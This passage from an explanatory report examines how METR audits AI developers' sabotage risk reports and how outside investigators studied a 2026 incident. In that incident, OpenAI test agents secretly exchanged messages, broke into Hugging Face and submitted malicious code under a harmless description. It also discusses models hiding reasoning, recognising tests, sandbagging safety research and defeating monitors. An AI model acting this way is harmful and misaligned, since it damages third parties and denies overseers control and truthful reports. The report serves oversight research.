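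A short format can also keep the most important caveat next to the number. In OpenAI's HealthBench table, Astra's entry for the professional version is "64.7 (68.2, 3185)", which the heading labels as the adjusted score, the raw score and the average answer length. The extra figures take little space and let a reader redo the calculation.

With layers like these, a hospital comparing six models wouldn't have to spend 13 hours reading every card in full. Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5.1 is four pages long and the healthcare results take up two more, so a reviewer could read both in about 15 minutes. The hospital could then spend most of its time examining the safety evidence relevant to its use and testing the best two or three models on its own questions.

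## METR's reviews of company risk reports

A hospital can skip the parts of a system card that don't affect its choice, but an auditor judging whether a developer's models are safe can skip less, because one weak step can undermine the whole argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this kind of audit. It reviews risk reports, which are developers' written arguments, with evidence, that the risk from their models is at a stated level. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic.

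METR's first review took ten weeks and its second took three. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for evaluating models, although companies give it model access and usage credits.

### Ten weeks on one report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible for the models then in use. Four people wrote the report, and two colleagues reviewed it internally.

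METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an outside review that officially began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft with "a small team" at METR, and ended with publication on 28 October, 69 days later. METR doesn't give the size of the team or the hours it worked, and it probably spent some of the 69 days waiting for answers.

Anthropic considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 could do serious damage, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It also argued that all nine were less likely because the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

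METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the claim about hidden reasoning was too broad. Anthropic had looked for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that Opus 4 can write out before it answers. METR pointed out that concealing a motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR still considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

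### A grid of claims

METR listed the report's claims and assessed each one separately to avoid judging the whole argument at once. For each claim, it assessed whether the reasoning supports the claim (analytical rigour), whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete (adequacy of information), and whether METR believes the claim, given the report and any other evidence (agreement). The 16 claims required 48 judgements, one of which didn't apply.

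METR used the same grid for a later model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), this time with 15 claims. The table shows four of them in shortened form.

| Claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals | sufficient | sufficient | agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | significant issues | sufficient | uncertain |
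| Its limited hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | significant issues | sufficient | agrees |
| Broad, deliberate underperformance on safety research adds little risk | significant issues | sufficient | mostly agrees |

METR accepted that Anthropic's tests had found nothing, but wasn't sure the tests would have detected a problem if there had been one. A single score for "evidence of good intentions" would have hidden that difference. The grid also let METR agree with a claim that Anthropic had supported with a weak argument, if other evidence supported it.

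The format resembles the 72-cell grid for choosing between six AI systems, but the cells depend on each other much more. METR marked down three of the eight routes to sabotage because all three relied on tests the model might recognise as tests. A reviewer who filled in each row separately could miss the connection or count one weakness as three. The grid reduces how much a reviewer has to remember, but someone still has to work out which rows each problem affects.

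Later reports are no simpler. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment starts on page 17 and runs past page 83. That section has eight main claims, two of which have four subclaims each, so judging all 16 claims and subclaims in three ways would again take 48 judgements. The report also has sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons.

### What a reviewer can't find by reading

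A risk report might leave out a fact that would change its conclusion, and a reviewer can't search for every such fact. During the pilot, METR therefore gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions behind METR's assessment and asked it to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether METR could see the model's full reasoning instead of a summary. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone with relevant knowledge could notice a mistake.

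Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on its models' reasoning, meaning that it had barely rewarded or punished them for what they wrote there. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for mentioning a bad plan might learn to stop mentioning the plan instead of giving it up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

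Anthropic itself had the wrong impression, so reading more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error. The correction mattered to the argument because METR cited the training pressure in one of its three remaining significant issues.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak reassurance. If one in five suitable employees knew of a discrepancy, an interview with one chosen at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew. Five interviews would have a 67% chance, and ten would have an 89% chance.

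While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop some issues and downgrade others. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, then changed the rating to minor after learning more about the results and how people had checked them. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those, which removed much of the remaining doubt.

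Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models at the secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena. It then told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR found other problems by comparing documents. The risk report stated that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But according to the system card, three had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR wondered whether they had felt pressure to do so. METR also noticed that the new report omitted the pilot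 report's condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, it might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anyone who had read both reports closely could have noticed the omission, so a reviewer who keeps working on the same developer has an advantage.

An outside request can also lead a developer to recheck its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR discovered that the scan had missed some, and then found a fourth case.

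Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as severe. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would take a person working 35 hours a week more than 80 years. At this scale, human reviewers can check only samples and the cases that software flags, so they depend on the search covering the right files.

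### When the report changes during the review

The Opus 4.6 review was much faster than the pilot. Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR submitted an updated review the next day and published it on 12 March. METR doesn't explain why this review was quicker, but it already had a grid, a severity scale and some knowledge of the argument. Updating the review took far less time than writing it, so a reviewer's capacity depends partly on how many of the reports are new.

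METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one created real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one would probably have affected the conclusion. METR reported no critical issues in either review.

In the pilot, an earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR removed 6 minor and 2 significant issues after Anthropic's revisions, which left 9 minor and 6 significant. These totals don't measure how accurate the reviewers were, and they aren't a score for the reviewers or the report.

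Anthropic changed the reports in response to METR's comments, so a shorter list of issues may mean that it supplied missing evidence, repaired its reasoning or made a claim more cautious. Only the first two would give readers better grounds to believe the conclusion, and none would show that METR's original objection was right. METR also added some new issues during the pilot. From the totals alone, a fall from 17 to 9 could mean that eight issues were dropped and none added, or that twelve were dropped and four added.

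The lists also can't show how many faults METR missed. Two independent teams could estimate this by reviewing the same report and comparing their lists. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

N = (a × b) / m

Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is then 30 faults, of which the teams have found 18 and missed 12. This may be too low, because both teams are likely to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap. METR's reviews and Anthropic's internal ones can't be combined to make such an estimate, because METR had seen drafts of the internal reviews, which also increases the overlap. Two people's criticisms of the same scientific paper overlapped very little, so one team's list is unlikely to be complete.

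Revisions are another problem, because the published version may differ from the one reviewed. In May 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's earlier section on automated research. One covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and in the other METR (2026) took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

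A version mismatch is harder to handle when it involves the system rather than a document. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A reviewer in that position can't say how well the released safeguards work, however thoroughly it tests other versions.

### Four companies or one

In early 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a broader project. METR assessed whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

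Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

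The resulting document is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. At 400 words a page, reading it once would take more than eight hours, so METR's work saves other reviewers time only if they can rely on the summary.

From August to October 2026, METR instead studied one company, Anthropic, in depth. Anthropic gave METR internal data for about 11 weeks to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the study. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times and often met with two Anthropic researchers, who also collected data and ran analyses for METR.

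The table compares these projects with METR's other reviews. It includes two tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, because METR published how much time and how many people those tests took. It leaves out METR's short investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Project | Scope | Time | Evidence beyond the public documents | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, 2025 | one report | 10 weeks | internal documents, checklist, follow-up questions, one interview | "small team" |
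| Opus 4.6 review, 2026 | one report | 3 weeks to the updated review | unredacted report, answers on over two dozen points | "small team" |
| Test of Anthropic's monitoring, 2026 | part of one company's systems | 3 weeks | attempts to defeat the systems | 1 |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | one company's system | 3 weeks | attempts to defeat the system | 2, one from Redwood Research |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | four companies | 1-month window, published 9 weeks later | internal models and private information | not published |
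| Misalignment section, October 2026 | one section of a report | not published | internal version of the report only | 3 named contributors |
| Study of research at Anthropic, 2026 | one question at one company | 11 weeks | internal data, about 15 interviews | not published |

These times can't be converted into a number of reports per reviewer, because most team sizes are missing and few of the projects addressed the same question. The tests of monitoring systems come closest to allowing such an estimate. One person spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. At that pace, one person would need 12 weeks to test a similar part at four companies, and nobody knows how many weaknesses would remain.

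METR can give its reviews more people as well as more time. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for these reviews and other projects. But each company's experts also have to spend time collecting data and answering questions, and METR can't hire more of them.

### What deeper access changed

METR had very different levels of access when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, METR could also use the 11-week study.

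METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR thought the public report understated how much research was accelerating. The two sections deal with different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what greater access would have changed in the lighter review.

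The earlier review of automated research better illustrates what access adds. In May, METR had already objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the work itself. A careful reader could find that gap in the report, but METR needed the internal data to learn whether such acceleration was happening.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also used the data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Interviews and polls alone could have given a misleading answer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as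 productive as they would be without AI. That figure describes employees' impressions of their own work and doesn't necessarily mean that the company's models improve 12 times as fast.

After 11 weeks, METR had found no major obstacle to further acceleration, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. NDTV also reports disagreements within the team. If METR had stopped after three weeks, it might have reached a different view of the obstacles, possibly with more confidence.

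### Evidence that readers can't see

In the pilot, METR compared the public report with the unredacted one. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, and judged whether the stated reasons were accurate and whether the balance between secrecy and transparency was reasonable. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about differences between models, and Anthropic added a description to the public report. The review gave readers an outside opinion on whether the redacted passages mattered. The Opus 4.6 report had only five redactions, and METR reported that they had little influence on its conclusions.

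The 11-week study had much heavier redactions. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on those points.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a second group of reviewers could still check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality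 terms.

Companies also had some control over whether and what METR published. Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 review and the October review of the misalignment section. It vetoed neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Companies had no right to approve the public version of the Frontier Risk Report, but they could withdraw without explanation until they approved the use of their private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it is.

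METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capability or safety. The report doesn't rank them by safety, although METR had seen private information from all four.

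## The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

When METR reviewed risk reports, the company often had evidence that METR lacked, but the outside researchers who investigated this incident had more evidence than they could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at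 Redwood Research, another AI safety research group.

### Seven minutes per transcript

Three people working for six days gives at most 18 person-days. Some may have been absent on some days, because Wijk and colleagues give the dates of their three visits in a footnote but don't say who was present each day. Even with all three there, each person would have had to cover 72 transcripts in an eight-hour day, or one every seven minutes. If they had read only the messages, they would have had about seven seconds for each. Some days were probably longer than eight hours, and the team also wrote and edited elsewhere, but doubling the hours would hardly have helped.

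Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI withheld the exact figures. If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 238 words a minute would need 53 hours to read one transcript and about 37 years of 35-hour weeks to read all 1,300.

The averages also hide how late most of the material arrived.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the inquiry |
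|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | about 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | main types of message identified, much activity missing |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | main projects and their chief coordinator identified |

On the last visit, about 1,000 of the transcripts were new and the team had at most six person-days left, which is less than three minutes per new transcript.

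Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After software reassembled them, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries they couldn't classify. The messages were short and full of abbreviations, so they made little sense without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. For example, the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

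### What the software read and what people read

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. On the last two visits, the investigators used it for twelve searches of the whole set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or trying to warn a human. A search worked roughly as follows:

1. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
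2. An AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It also searched some of the transcripts for context.
3. The agent wrote a document with its conclusions and the best examples.
4. The investigators read what they could of the document and checked some of the evidence.

OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, the model could in principle have processed all of them in under four minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits over the six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. That is a lot for a small organisation, but paying a person to spend 53 hours reading each transcript would cost much more.

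The human investigators read many of the messages and excerpts from many of the transcripts. The AI agents chose most of these excerpts, but the investigators also read some picked at random and some that OpenAI's researchers recommended. They spoke to nine of those researchers in some depth.

The AI agents' analysis was shorter than the record it replaced, which nobody could finish, but it still ran to well over 1,000 pages. At 400 words a page, reading 1,000 pages once would take 28 hours, about a fifth of the 144 hours in 18 eight-hour days. The team couldn't finish the analysis, and for three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

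### Testing whether the record was complete

An investigator who reads every available transcript can still miss the main events if the transcripts that record them are missing. The first 285 or so transcripts came from OpenAI's searches for signs of the break-in, and the investigators didn't know how much those searches had missed.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and asked an AI agent to find who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three of those. With so few messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share of attack messages whose writers the agent could find is wide, from 4% to 48%, but all of it is below half.

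OpenAI then searched more carefully and found the writers of six of the 15 in the same transcripts, so the AI agent had missed half of those it could have found. OpenAI also drew a much larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that used the main message board.

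Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the new set with another 100 messages. The AI agent found the exact action behind 93 and the probable writer of six more. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because 99 out of 100 gives a confidence interval that starts at 94.6%.

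This simple test may have been the most valuable check in the inquiry. Before the second visit, the investigators had offered to publish from the existing transcripts, as long as they could describe the gaps. If the inquiry had ended after that visit, it would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

Small samples often miss rare behaviour. On the earlier visits, the investigators often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for a given behaviour. A later search of the full set found between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which it did. Even if there were six cases, all in different transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one. Finding rare cases required searching every transcript, which only software could do in the time available.

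### Checking what the software found

The investigators could check some of the AI agents' work against known answers. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so an AI agent wrote a program to estimate it from moments when an agent under investigation had seen the time. The investigators tested the program by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These tests were easier than estimating the time of a typical action, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the program's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

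The investigators had no such answer key for the agents' motives. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The AI agent that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the write-up, but its review made the analysis worse. It suggested that the first agent had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

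The two AI agents probably shared a bias, as AI reviewers of scientific papers often do. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have.

Other errors were more ordinary. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation". The investigators asked the agents to set out their arguments and evidence in a form people could check, but the results were still often hard to follow.

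False alarms are fairly easy to handle when there are few of them. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, of which four to seven were wrong. If checking each result took half an hour, the investigators would spend 50 to 100 minutes for each real case. They would have to read more than 200 transcripts on average to find a real case by reading at random.

Missed cases are harder to detect. One search identified 96 transcripts with a certain behaviour, but the investigators knew of several others it had missed. A random check of 300 items is practical for short code changes, but at 53 hours per transcript, reading 300 transcripts in which a search found nothing would take over eight years. Planting known examples would take less work, although they may be easier to spot than real ones.

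### How confident the investigators were

The basic facts are the most certain. Software could count the messages, the team could trace nearly all of a random sample of them to their writers, and several sources agreed on when the attack happened. The figure of about 700 participants is less certain because it depends on how a model classified each transcript.

Some percentages also depended heavily on how the behaviour was defined. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in one kind of deception under a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used a looser definition that included related behaviour.

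Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, but they couldn't rule out clearer examples of such intent, especially if there were only a few. They also included stories about individual agents that they hadn't been able to verify by reading the transcripts closely. Part of the record was unreliable, so careful reading alone couldn't settle every question.

They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors and written clearer summaries. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

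### Was the inquiry too narrow?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were outside the agreed scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident.

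Critics argue that the team was too small, and its remit too narrow, for a proper independent inquiry. They also object that the team relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The two call for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

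In July, before the visits began, METR proposed a much fuller investigation. The table compares that proposal, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators had.

| METR's proposal for a full investigation | The August inquiry |
|---|---|
| run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack |
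| complete transcripts or test environments | transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, but only on the last visit |
| interviews with staff | nine researchers in some depth |
| searches of the training data for similar incidents | outside the scope |
| weeks or months | six days at OpenAI |

METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. More readers would have made the August findings more reliable, but without access to the model and its training, they couldn't have shown how the behaviour arose.

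The investigators' independence had limits too. OpenAI supplied the computing credits and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

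OpenAI extended the investigators' two-day visit to six days, raised the limits on computing and provided far more transcripts after they showed what was missing. METR's proposal allows for narrower early investigations that establish basic facts quickly. The August inquiry did that fairly well, but it gives no reason for reassurance about the questions it didn't cover.

### Do AI critiques improve people's judgement?

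The investigators couldn't measure how much AI had improved their judgement, because nobody had a correct account of the incident to compare with theirs. Researchers can measure this more directly with shorter material, where experts can check the mistakes.

An early example is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. For code containing real errors made by a language model, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also found more bugs than the contractors, but reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it found about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

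That model is long out of date, but false alarms still take time to check. In the study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, experts took about seven minutes to judge each criticism. Including the time they spent on criticisms that were wrong, minor or poorly supported, they needed about 12 minutes for each useful criticism from GPT-5.2 and 15 minutes for each one from the best human. The AI's useful criticisms therefore took no more checking time than the human's, but only because the experts could check them against a single paper. If each claim about a long transcript took an hour to check and 60% were sound, reviewers would spend 100 minutes for each sound claim.

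How software presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues gave people an AI assistant to help them check whether a language model's statements were true. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much, a form of automation bias, when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence.

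This suggests that, for a long record, AI tools should show reviewers the original passages before interpreting them. Reviewers could then form their own view of the malicious code, for example, before reading an AI agent's account of it. They would still depend on the tools to choose the right passages.

Greenblatt believes incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. This is an informed impression from one investigation. The experiments on critiques can't confirm or refute it because their participants could read all the material.
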